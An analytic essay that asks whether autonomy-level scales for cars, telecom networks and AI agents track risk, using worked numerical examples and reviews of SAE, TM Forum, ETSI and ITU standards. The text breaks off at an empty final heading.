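# Do Autonomy Levels Track Risk? Driving, Telecom Networks and AI Agents Compared

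## What autonomy levels are and what tracking risk would require

An autonomy level is a number on an ordered scale for how much of a task a system does without a person. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Engineers devised such scales to think about how to divide work between operators and computers, and regulators, buyers and safety teams have since adopted them. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, noted that in many US states Level 2 was the highest level of driving automation companies could sell without formal regulation.

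A rule like that makes sense only if the number is related to how much harm a system does. That is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer without clear definitions of "risk" and "track."

### A scale for undersea robots

The format goes back to work on machines that a person operates from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. Their ten-step scale is best known in a shortened form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, and which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints. In paraphrase:

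1. The person makes every decision and takes every action, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
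9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Different steps vary different things. From 2 to 4 the computer's advice gets narrower, 5 and 6 differ in how a person can stop it, and from 7 to 9 the only change is in what the person hears afterwards. Losing the veto between 6 and 7 could easily matter more than everything above it. The list also ignores what the action is. An arm that acts and then reports back is at step 7 whether it moves a camera or cuts a cable.

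Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so one system could have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. Most later scales went back to a single number.

Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that the published descriptions of the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan added in 2018 that nobody had meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation".

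The format spread to several fields anyway. SAE International, a society of engineers, publishes *J3016* (2021), a standard with six levels, 0 to 5, for how a person and a machine split the driving. Telecom companies grade their networks on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association, which also runs from 0 to 5. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a command line, have several competing scales. One of these, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels. Railways grade the automation of trains, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) mentions degrees of autonomy for medical robots and aircraft.

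### Risk, exposure and severity

Risk has two parts: how often harm occurs per unit of use, and how bad it is when it occurs. The amount of use is the exposure, for example miles driven or actions taken. How bad an incident is, once it has happened, is its severity. A count of incidents contains neither, and it can point the wrong way. Take two invented fleets of delivery robots:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
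| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | 2 million | 1 million |
| Incidents | 24 | 2 |
| Incidents per million miles | 12 | 2 |
| Average harm per incident | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Total harm | $48,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm per million miles | $24,000 | $100,000 |

Fleet A looks twelve times worse than Fleet B by raw count and six times worse per mile. But when severity is included, Fleet B does about four times as much harm per mile as Fleet A.

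The calculation in the last row is a sum over kinds of incident:

risk per unit of exposure = Σ (incidents of that kind per unit of exposure × severity of that kind)

This is the simplest way to combine the two parts, but it has problems. It needs a single unit for severity, and there is no neutral way to measure scraped paint and a death in the same unit. It treats one $100,000 accident as equal to fifty $2,000 accidents, although a regulator might reasonably fear the single large one more. Fleet B's figure is also based on two accidents, so a third of the same size would raise it by half. Severe harm is usually rare, so there is often the least data for the part of the sum that matters most.

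Incident records can also omit one of the fleets. Suppose the law requires a report only when damage exceeds $10,000, and all of Fleet A's incidents are close to its average. Fleet A would then be missing from the official data. If two industries have different cutoffs, known as reporting thresholds, their records can't be compared directly.

Miles driven are a reasonable first measure of exposure for cars, and customers served multiplied by hours of service would work for a telecom network. The choice is less obvious for AI agents, because counting actions would treat a thousand file searches the same as a thousand bank transfers, which could do more harm.

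### Levels are ranks, not quantities

Autonomy levels are ordinal, so they give only an order. Level 4 does not mean twice as much autonomy as Level 2, just as finishing a race fourth does not mean taking twice as long as the runner who finished second. The gap between Levels 1 and 2 may also differ from the gap between Levels 3 and 4, in risk or in anything else.

People average them all the same. In TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025*, a researcher at the operator put the "overall or average autonomous level" of its production network at 2.85. (The figure is some years old.)

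A network with a higher average autonomy level can have automated less work. Suppose one network has a process at Level 1 and another at Level 4, for an average of 2.5, while a second network has two processes at Level 2, for an average of 2. If moving a process from Level 1 to Level 2 saves 50 staff hours a week and each later step saves another 10, the first network saves 70 hours, all from its Level 4 process, and the second saves 100. Anyone who averages levels assumes that the steps are equal in size, and should say in what unit and on what evidence. Reporting how many processes are at each level avoids the problem.

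SAE International is even stricter. It calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name categories and don't rank them by merit or sophistication, and it rules out fractions such as 2.5. The levels are still ordered in that the machine takes over more of the driving as the number rises, but this doesn't establish whether risk follows the same order.

### Four tests

A level tracks risk if knowing it improves predictions of how often or how badly a system will do harm. The level need not cause the harm. It could track risk because companies automate dangerous jobs first, in which case lowering the level would make nobody safer. Whether a level tracks risk can be divided into four tests: direction, likeness, added information and agreement.

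For autonomy levels to track risk, risk must either keep rising or keep falling as the level rises. It might instead peak in the middle, because people are bad at monitoring machines. Canellas and Haga cite nearly 70 years of research against relying on human supervision in dangerous settings without designing for the supervisor's limits. A level at which the machine acts and a person monitors might therefore be riskier than either end of the scale. The level number would still help someone who knew where the peak was, but a higher number wouldn't consistently mean more risk or less.

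Whether autonomy levels track risk may also depend on the kind of harm. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) separates risks that grow with an agent's autonomy, risks that come with a countervailing benefit, and risks that exist at every level because they come from the underlying model. When these are combined, total risk could change with autonomy in almost any way.

*Likeness* means that systems at the same level carry similar risk. SAE International's Level 4 covers automated parking, high-speed driving and the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades. Suppose Level 3 features averaged 30 units of harm per million miles and Level 4 features averaged 40, while individual Level 4 features ranged from 1 to 100. Risk would rise with the level, as the direction test requires, but knowing the level would hardly help someone decide about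 a particular car.

*Added information.* The level should still predict harm once the task and setting are known. This is probably the hardest test to pass. Suppose Level 2 and Level 4 cars both crash once per million miles on motorways and five times per million miles in cities. If Level 2 cars do 90% of their driving on motorways and Level 4 cars do 90% of theirs in cities, their overall rates are 1.4 and 4.6 crashes per million miles. Level 4 then looks more than three times as dangerous, even though both levels have the same crash rate in each setting.

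Software can also have a lot of autonomy and very little reach. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. Reach depends on permission, meaning what a system is allowed and able to access or change, which is separate from how closely anyone watches it.

A level that fails this test can still be of some use. In the motorway example, an insurer who knew nothing else about a car would judge its risk better with the level than without it, and better still by asking where the car drives.

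Tracking risk would require *agreement*, meaning that two assessors would give the same system the same level. SAE International writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", that they reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and that no set of tests can conclusively verify them. A prototype that its maker intends as Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. An investigator who went by what the human was doing might well call it Level 2. Telecom operators can grade themselves, and Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* reports that 45 of them have used TM Forum's self-assessment tool since its launch in 2024.

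For AI agents, the first problem is choosing a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found no standard way in the field to classify or measure autonomy. An agent that can launch other agents but needs a person's approval for risky steps would be at the top level in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) because it can launch agents, but one level below the top on Feng and colleagues' scale because it needs approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* tries to make ratings more consistent by having assessors inspect an agent's code.

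Disagreement between assessors matters because errors in the assigned level make any relation between level and harm harder to detect. But two assessors will agree if they both copy the manufacturer's label, so passing this test means little unless the levels also pass the other three.

### Three readings of the number, and an objection

The three industries use similar-looking scales for different purposes. SAE International treats a level as a description of who drives and who must take over when something fails, and the level does not rate performance. On this reading, calling a feature unsafe because of its level is a mistake, and no crash record could prove the scale wrong.

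Telecom operators see a higher level as progress. According to TM Forum's *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks?*, they need to reach Level 4 for networks that make decisions without human input, and they hope to gain efficiency, better service and new revenue. This isn't a direct claim about risk, but operators would probably not consider a higher level progress if it made outages worse.

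Many writers on AI agents treat a higher autonomy level as more dangerous. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use Feng and colleagues' scale and map Levels 1 and 2 to low risk, Levels 3 and 4 to medium and Level 5 to high. They also score agents on twelve dimensions, including reversibility (whether anyone can undo an action), and a high score on any one of these puts the agent in the top tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* supports the danger reading by arguing that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a single misuse or malfunction. Of the three readings, this one implies most clearly that risk should rise with the autonomy level.

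The objection to all three is that a single number for the machine's share of the work omits too much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. Canellas and Haga argue that the driving levels describe what the automation can do but ignore how driver and machine work together. Shneiderman objects to using a single scale because it makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control, even though a camera or an elevator can be highly automated and leave its user in charge. Shneiderman also cites a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found levels of autonomy attractive as a basis for planning development but "unproductive" in practice.

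## Driving levels as a description of who drives

A driving level is best defended as a kind of job description. SAE International defines the job, which it calls the dynamic driving task, as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers and signaling to others. Deciding where and when to go isn't part of it. The level describes which parts of the job fall to a machine and which to a person, not how well either does them.

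### Five questions about a feature

Five questions settle the level of a feature:

1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it do both at the same time?
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding?
4. Does it also handle the fallback, meaning whatever has to happen when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions?
5. Does it work only in certain operating conditions, such as motorways, daylight or low speeds?

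The first four questions build on each other, so the level is the number answered yes. The fifth separates Level 4 from Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | One each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
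| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" means anywhere a typically skilled person could drive, so a Level 5 car could still stop for a flood or a white-out. People often call Level 2 features "driver assistance", which is SAE International's official name for Level 1.

Because of the word "sustained" in the first question, automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control don't count towards a level. They act only for a moment, and the driver's job stays the same. A car with emergency braking and a car without it can both be at Level 0, even though the braking is there to prevent crashes.

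The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, used General Motors' Super Cruise to explain the change. Super Cruise steered and controlled speed with the driver's hands off the wheel, but it was still Level 2 because it did not respond to everything on the road or guarantee a warning when something went wrong. A camera therefore checked that the driver was paying attention. Wendling also rejected the label "Level 2-Plus", which some suppliers use for their more capable systems, because a person either has to watch the road or doesn't.

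Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the person or the system provides the fallback. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay ready to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request, and the person should also notice an obvious fault such as broken suspension. At Level 4 the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without help, for example on the shoulder. Some Level 3 features can also do this when there is a shoulder, but they might fail on a bridge without one, to use Wendling's example. A feature that can't guarantee the stop stays at Level 3.

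The person whose role determines the level need not be in the car. Wendling described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone in an operations center steers it around with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the maneuver. The maneuver would look the same to an onlooker, and the labels don't indicate which version is safer.

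### One car at four levels

It is a common misconception that the levels apply to whole vehicles, as Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, points out. They apply to features. Take a car with three of them:

- *Adaptive cruise control* keeps a set speed and a safe gap to the car ahead while the driver steers. Only the first question gets a yes, so it is Level 1.
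- *Highway assistance* steers as well, but the driver has to keep watching. It is Level 2.
- *A traffic jam feature* does the whole driving task in dense traffic on a motorway, and issues a request to the driver when the jam clears. It is Level 3.

A driver commuting to work might leave home with every driving feature off (Level 0), turn on cruise control on a main road (Level 1), switch to highway assistance on the motorway (Level 2), and read the news while the car drives through a traffic jam (Level 3). When the jam clears, the driver takes over again. If the car then hits something with every feature off, the crash happened at Level 0, even if it is marketed as a Level 3 car.

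SAE International therefore distinguishes a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system (a system at Levels 3 to 5) from a vehicle that such a system is operating. To compare harm across levels, researchers need to know whether the system was operating during each crash and over how many miles it operated. If drivers use a fleet's Level 3 feature for only 2% of the distance, the fleet's total mileage overstates the feature's exposure.

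### Why watching the car can't settle its level

SAE International calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and "technical rather than legal". The levels impose no requirements. If a feature sometimes needs a remote person for the fallback, it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, but that doesn't make it "non-compliant".

The definitions state the minimum functions a feature must perform, without setting a minimum standard of safety. A Level 2 feature must steer and control speed, but J3016 does not limit how often it may drift out of its lane.

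Levels are based on the manufacturer's intent because you can't tell a car's level from how it drives. Suppose a Level 3 car and a Level 4 car drive the same motorway for an hour without a fault. They behave identically, because they differ only in who would have handled a failure. A longer test would help, but it could never cover every failure for which the system might need a person.

Poor performance doesn't change a feature's level. A feature that its maker designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't handle. People also keep their roles when they perform them badly. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still what SAE International calls the "fallback-ready user", and a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is still the driver.

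This makes the levels consistent, but it weakens the claim that they describe who drives, because they describe only who is supposed to drive. The definition of Level 3 includes an expectation that the person will respond appropriately to a request to take over, and a manufacturer can hold that expectation in good faith and be wrong. The level then describes the design accurately but not what happens on the road. What happens on the road matters more for research on harm, and a crash record that gives only the level doesn't show whether the person was doing the job the level assigned.

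Wendling defended J3016 fairly modestly, as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and coherent, and without which people could not even have their arguments about it. This seems right as a defense of the vocabulary, but it gives no reason to expect the levels to track risk.

### German and American precursors

The history of SAE International's levels supports the view that they describe roles. The levels descend from work by a project group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. To work out how German law applied to automated driving, the group had to know what the driver still had to do. In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues defined five degrees by the driver's remaining tasks: driver only, assisted, partial, high and full automation. "High" roughly matches SAE Level 3. "Full" is close to SAE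 Level 4, since the system can always return the car to a safe state but works only within set limits.

Gasser and colleagues considered danger separately from the definitions. They discussed the theoretical effect of automation on accidents in its own chapter. They also treated speed as a second dimension, because a slow car can stop sooner and its driver nearly always has time to correct it. A parking system and a motorway system can therefore have the same degree of automation but pose very different problems.

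SAE International largely adopted the German scheme for its first edition in January 2014. It added a level for driving without limits on operating conditions, changed the names to fit, and defined supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task.

In 2013, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. It defined five levels, 0 to 4, for vehicles instead of features, and included responsibility for safety in the definitions. At Level 1 the driver is "solely responsible for safe operation", and at Level 4 safe operation rests on the automated system alone.

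NHTSA also counted stability control and automatic braking as Level 1. It had required stability control on all new light vehicles from model year 2011, so every such vehicle sold in the United States was at least Level 1 on its scale. On SAE International's scale, a car with stability control and no other automation is Level 0. A comparison of crash rates at Levels 0 and 1 would therefore partly measure the benefit of stability control on NHTSA's scale but not on SAE's, even if the cars and crashes were the same.

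A Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership research consortium compared all three schemes. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* concluded that SAE International's levels best fitted the five factors the project had derived for defining levels. This is only moderate support, because the consortium chose the factors itself and later editions of J3016 drew on its work.

SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly produced the April 2021 edition, which appears to be still in force. Work on a successor to ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* began in August 2023, and the plan is to issue it as a technical specification. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed ISO's 2021 edition as current but under review, and no published replacement had appeared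 in the catalogues.

### Does a change of role change the risk?

Even if a level only assigns roles, it can be relevant to safety, because who does a job usually affects how well it gets done.

Suppose a feature meets 1,000 hazards and mishandles 50 of them. At Level 2 a driver is watching and catches 90% of those mistakes, so 5 hazards go unhandled. If the maker now tells the driver to stop watching and leaves the software alone, all 50 go unhandled. The change of role by itself has made the car ten times worse. If the maker first improves the software until it mishandles only 2 hazards in 1,000, the car without a watching driver does better than the old one with a driver. In general:

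share of hazards unhandled = share the system mishandles × share of those mistakes the driver misses

With no driver watching, the last term is 1, so the system is at least as safe as the supervised version if it mishandles no more than 5 hazards in 1,000. That threshold depends heavily on the supervising driver, and would be 25 in 1,000 for one who catches only half of the system's mistakes. The level number includes neither the system's error rate nor the driver's catch rate, so it can't be used to tell which side of the threshold a car is on.

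The formula also leaves out the harm people do by stepping in. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may prevent the user of a Level 4 or 5 system from handling the fallback "in order to reduce crash risk". Its examples include cars travelling in a fast convoy with small gaps, where a person may not be able to drive safely and the system may delay handing over until the car has left the convoy. Wendling similarly argued that a Level 3 car has to manage anything urgent itself, because handing over in the middle of an emergency makes no sense.

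So a role can raise or lower risk, and SAE International's own examples depend on that. The sponsors of the early schemes knew this too. NHTSA planned to focus its human factors research on Levels 2 and 3, including the risks of interrupting someone busy with something else. Gasser and colleagues listed human monitoring and the transfer of control among the important open questions. The definitions don't cover how well people monitor or handle transfers of control.

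A level still has some legitimate uses in a safety claim, such as showing which evidence to ask for. A Level 2 feature needs evidence that drivers keep watching, a Level 3 feature needs evidence that they take over in time, and a Level 4 feature needs evidence that the system can stop safely by itself. Evidence of good lane keeping would not establish any of these.

The level can also be a safety instruction. Calling a car Level 3 tells buyers that they may stop watching while the feature is on. If the feature needs supervision, the claim is dangerous because it misstates the driver's role. Wendling said that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability, and that its competitors would probably call it out.

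A company can't legitimately offer its cars' level as evidence that they are safe. Nothing in J3016 implies that Level 4 cars are safer than Level 2 cars, or that they are less safe.

### Keeping the levels and adding to them

Most defenders of the levels don't claim that the level alone is enough. SAE International itself writes that describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately requires both its level and its operating conditions. Level and operating conditions are independent in principle, and combining them in a single scale was a simplification. A Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather may need much better technology than a Level 4 shuttle on an enclosed track.

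Fernández Llorca calls the levels "a very solid basis" and thinks improving them makes more sense than starting again. The proposal names the person's role more plainly. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver assists the system as a backup, and at Levels 4 and 5 the driver is a passenger. The proposal also goes further than SAE International's technical definitions by assigning responsibility, which is shared at Level 3. Fernández Llorca accepts that the scheme has gaps, such as what should happen when a Level 3 driver doesn't respond, and considers Level 3 perhaps a necessary step but not a desirable one.

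In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) propose a more detailed supplement. They object mainly to using the SAE levels as the *only* way to classify systems. They keep the number as a "level of responsibility" and add a short code for the country, other road users, road type, weather and light, speed, and any special requirements. For example, an entry might describe a Level 4 feature for US highways, in mixed traffic, by day or night, in dry or wet weather without frost, at up to 60 km/h. They also add a readiness scale modelled on NASA's. Simulation is enough for its third and fourth steps, the fifth needs a complete vehicle, and the sixth needs vehicles on the road.

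Betz and colleagues report that the heads of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed replacing the levels with four distinctions: eyes on or off, hands on or off, driver or no driver, and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. These are probably clearer for a buyer, but they still mostly describe who does what, which suggests that critics of the levels also need a description of roles.

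The supplements would allow a fairer test of the levels. With the code from Betz and colleagues, a researcher could compare Level 2 and Level 4 features on the same type of road, at similar speeds and in similar weather, to check whether the level adds information.

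## Telecom levels as a measure of progress

Running a telecom network involves planning capacity, connecting customers, watching for faults and repairing them. TM Forum and its member operators count it as progress when software takes over more of this work. They argue that networks have become too complex to run by hand, that manual work is slow and prone to error, and that a network that can find and fix its own faults will cost less and serve customers better.

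TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), the white paper that introduced the levels, calls Level 5 the "ultimate goal" of network evolution. It says how long a broken service takes to fix at each level: weeks at Level 0, days at Level 1, hours at Level 2, minutes at Level 3 and seconds at Level 4. At Level 5, services "never fail". These descriptions show what each level should look like and are not based on measurements. If they were accurate, the harm from faults would shrink steadily as the level rose, whereas many writers on AI agents expect the reverse.

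Operators have both financial and customer-service reasons to automate their networks. The white paper cites World Economic Forum data suggesting that automation could add $9 billion in operating profit by making outages fewer and shorter. TM Forum's *Why network core stability is an autonomous networking challenge* describes a survey in which 91% of operators named better customer experience as a reason for adopting autonomous networks, making it the most common reason.

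### Who does what at each level

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) grades five functions. *Execution* is making changes to the network, and *awareness* is collecting information about its condition. *Analysis* is working out what is wrong or about to go wrong, and *decision* is choosing what to do about it. *Intent* is turning a goal, such as smooth video calls at a stadium on match day, into requirements for the network.

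| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 Partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 High | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

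Levels 1 to 4 apply to selected scenarios, and Level 5 applies to all scenarios. Software carries out every change from Level 2 upwards, so the levels above Level 2 differ only in who does the rest of the work.

3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level* applies the same idea to faults. (3GPP is the partnership of standards bodies that writes mobile network specifications.) At Level 2 the system collects all the data about a fault and carries out the repair commands, but engineers diagnose the fault and choose the remedy. At Level 3 the system also finds the root cause and, for certain faults, chooses the remedy.

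TM Forum's table has changed slightly since 2019. In the 2019 version, people did all the awareness work at Level 1 and all the analysis at Level 2. A network whose engineers did all the analysis could count as Level 2 in 2019 but not in 2024. If anything, this change makes operators' progress look smaller than it was.

### From tasks to a single score

TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (IG1252, 2023) sets out how to assess all or part of a network. An assessor first picks one process in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network (the masts and radio equipment that phones connect to), then breaks it into tasks under the five functions and scores each task with a questionnaire. According to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, the questionnaire builds on grading standards from bodies such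 as 3GPP and the European standards organization ETSI, and adds weights and detailed scoring criteria. About two dozen operators tried it in 2024. The first results showed that TM Forum had to revise the questions before it could make the scores comparable.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has its own rating methods. ITU's *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020), also known as Y.3173, rates networks along several dimensions and has an appendix relating them to SAE International's driving levels. A 2023 ITU recommendation, M.3385, explains how to calculate ratings for the systems that operate and manage networks. TTC, a Japanese standards body, adopted M.3385 as *Intelligence levels evaluation framework of artificial intelligence enhanced telecom operation and management* (2026).

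3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* combines its grades differently from ETSI's *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); Evaluation of categories for AI application to Networks* (2024).

| Framework | What assessors grade | How they combine the grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TM Forum, IG1252 | Tasks within one process and one part of the network | Weighted scores |
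| 3GPP, TS 28.100 | Whether people, the system or both do each type of task | No formula |
| ETSI, GR ENI 010 | Five dimensions of an application, or six phases of running a network | Weighted sum for an application; plain average or weighted sum for a network |
| ITU, M.3385 | Tasks, grouped into sub-functions and functions | Weighted sum |

3GPP's table matches TM Forum's 2024 table cell for cell. 3GPP describes a network's overall level only as a "comprehensive reflection" of the levels of its parts, but it requires full autonomy in every part and every scenario for the top level.

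ETSI scores several dimensions by the share of the work the system does. For decisions, a share below 50% scores 1, 50% to 75% scores 2, 75% to 90% scores 3, above 90% scores 4, and 100% scores 5. A network that makes 95% of its own decisions therefore gets a 4, whether the 5% left to engineers are the most dangerous decisions or the most trivial.

ETSI allows a whole network's score to be either a plain average of the scores for the six phases, from planning to optimization, or a weighted sum of them. It concedes that the average hides differences between phases and that the choice of weights is subjective.

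ETSI also checks the score against performance. In one of its examples, a business customer's dedicated line should be unavailable for no more than an hour a month on average at Level 2, half an hour at Level 3 and 0.3 hours at Level 4. If a network misses the target for its level, ETSI considers the result "not convincing". The targets are for reference only, but the check is sensible. It also complicates research, because a finding of less downtime at higher ETSI levels would partly reflect the check itself.

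### ETSI's responsibility index

ETSI suggests that a level may be less a technical matter than a question of which decisions the operator has delegated. Its Autonomous Network Responsibility Index measures this delegation. Assessors draw up one grid for parts of the network, such as radio and transport, and another for services, such as voice calls. Each has a column for every phase of the work. They score each cell on a scale that, in paraphrase, runs:

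1. The operator is responsible for the decision.
2. The network has tools that support the operator's decision.
3. The network recommends a decision and shows its possible side effects.
4. The network also makes decisions alone, but only in off-peak hours.
5. The network makes all decisions and calls in experts for severe, unforeseeable events.

The index is a weighted average of two grid scores, each of which is a weighted average across its grid. Responsibility belongs to whoever makes the final decision, even if someone else carries it out. For example, if the network decides to expand a data center and a crew installs the servers, ETSI assigns the decision to the network.

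ETSI's index is the telecom measure closest to SAE International's levels, because it grades who has which role. But SAE International gives each driving feature a single division of roles, whereas ETSI averages many roles into one number. An index of 3 could describe a network that only makes recommendations, or one that decides alone in half the cells and plays no part in decisions in the other half.

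### Two networks with the same average

Suppose assessors grade two networks on five equally weighted tasks:

| Task | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the fault | 4 | 4 |
| Diagnose it | 4 | 4 |
| Choose a remedy | 4 | 4 |
| Make the change | 4 | 1 |
| Check the change | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Network A changes itself but leaves nearly all the checking to people. If it makes 500 changes a night and the engineers have time to check 50, 450 go unchecked. In Network B, engineers make the changes and software checks them. Most people would want to know which network they had, but they can't tell from the average.

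The yes-or-no questions behind the driving levels don't allow this kind of trade-off, because good steering can't make up for a missing fallback. TM Forum's own table is similar if read strictly. The blueprint counts both making and verifying a repair as execution. From Level 2 upwards, the system must do all the execution, so both networks would be at Level 1.

Averaging does help an operator follow its progress. If Network A started with a 1 on every task, it has automated a great deal, but a rule that reported only the lowest grade would show no improvement. Publishing the lowest grade next to the average would solve most of the problem. ETSI recommends a radar chart of all five dimensions, which would also show any weak dimension.

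ITU's M.3385 includes a worked example with the same weakness. It rates a system for troubleshooting 5G and later networks, using this formula:

level = Σ (function weight × sub-function weight × task weight × task score)

| Function | Weight | Score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | 0.10 | 2.49 | 0.249 |
| Data collection | 0.26 | 4.00 | 1.040 |
| Analysis | 0.48 | 3.60 | 1.728 |
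| Decision | 0.11 | 2.59 | 0.285 |
| Execution | 0.05 | 3.40 | 0.170 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.47 |

One of the tasks under "decision" is to simulate a proposed fix before applying it. This task scores 2 and accounts for 34% of its function's weight but less than 4% of the total weight. If the operator went back to doing it by hand, the task's score would fall to 1, but the overall score would fall only from 3.47 to 3.43. With the most advanced automation possible, the overall score would rise only to 3.58.

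A check can score 2 and still work well. In TTC's version of the standard, 1 means that people do the task and the system helps record the result, 2 means that the system follows fixed rules, and 5 means that it follows rules that it generates and improves itself. A simple fixed rule that catches every bad change would therefore score lower than a self-improving one that misses half of them.

The weights come from experts, who compare the items in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other. ETSI's version of the scale runs from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). Although it can't show whether the experts' priorities are right, a consistency test then checks whether their answers fit together. For example, if analysis is three times as important as data collection, and data collection is twice as important as execution, analysis should be about six times as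 important as execution.

The people who set the weights could also decide that "important" means important for preventing harm. If checking had 60% of the weight in the earlier example and the other tasks had 10% each, Network A would score 2.2 and Network B 3.7. Weighted sums can therefore partly reflect risk, but the standards don't require anyone to set the weights that way.

### Level 4 targets and reported gains

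Most operators are aiming for Level 4, which TM Forum describes as a move from machines assisting people to people assisting machines. By November 2024, more than 60 companies had signed its manifesto on working towards Level 4, and more than a dozen operators had pledged to reach it in several parts of their networks between 2025 and 2027. The blueprint focuses on 20 scenarios until 2027, with more complex ones to follow from 2028 to 2030.

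The blueprint's targets include:

- *Faults.* No major faults in a year, and automatic handling of at least 90% of the types of fault. The target for repair time is a blank for each operator to fill in.
- *Home broadband complaints.* Technicians handle fewer than 45% of complaints on site, down from more than 65%, and take under 15 minutes instead of more than 45.
- *Radio performance.* Software closes more than 60% of optimization tickets by itself.
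- *Energy.* Savings at base stations grow by 10% a year.

In 2025 TM Forum announced that several operators were already seeing large benefits (Fierce Network, *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*). The figures cover faults, staff time and energy, but not repair times or complaints.

| Operator | Reported gain | Missing from the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
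| China Mobile | 80% fewer major network faults | The starting date, the number of faults and what counts as major |
| China Mobile | Over 3,200 person-years of labor and 4 billion kWh of electricity saved | The period, and what the network would otherwise have used |
| China Telecom | 1 billion kWh of electricity saved | The same |
| Telefónica Vivo | Efficiency gains of "up to 90%" in route convergence, and 60% less time to approve budgets | The starting times and the typical gain |

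The announcement names no outside body that measured these gains. TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, said that its benchmarking tools had validated the results, but those tools grade autonomy and don't measure faults or electricity use. TM Forum also launched an independent audit of operators' self-assessed levels. The Danish operator TDC NET was the first to pass, with a Level 4 rating for saving energy in its radio network. Even in that case, the announcement mentions only "a path to" lower operating costs.

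The gains may well be real. An 80% fall in major faults would be impressive from almost any starting point, and it would be direct evidence that automation can reduce harm. But without a baseline, readers cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of new equipment or an unusually bad starting year. Good management may also explain both the fewer faults and the faster rise to higher levels. A better test would be for one operator to automate some regions a year before others and compare faults in the two groups over that year.

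Level 4 is still uncommon. In the same announcement, an IBM executive said that only 6% of operators reported having Level 4 networks. China Telecom was aiming for Level 4 in 40% of its most valuable scenarios by the end of 2025, and Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* mentions reports that China Mobile had completed Level 4 trials and planned to deploy it nationwide over three years. In June 2026 TM Forum published another white paper, *Scaling to AN Level 4 to unlock network value*, on how operators could move towards Level 4.

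### The industry's own doubts

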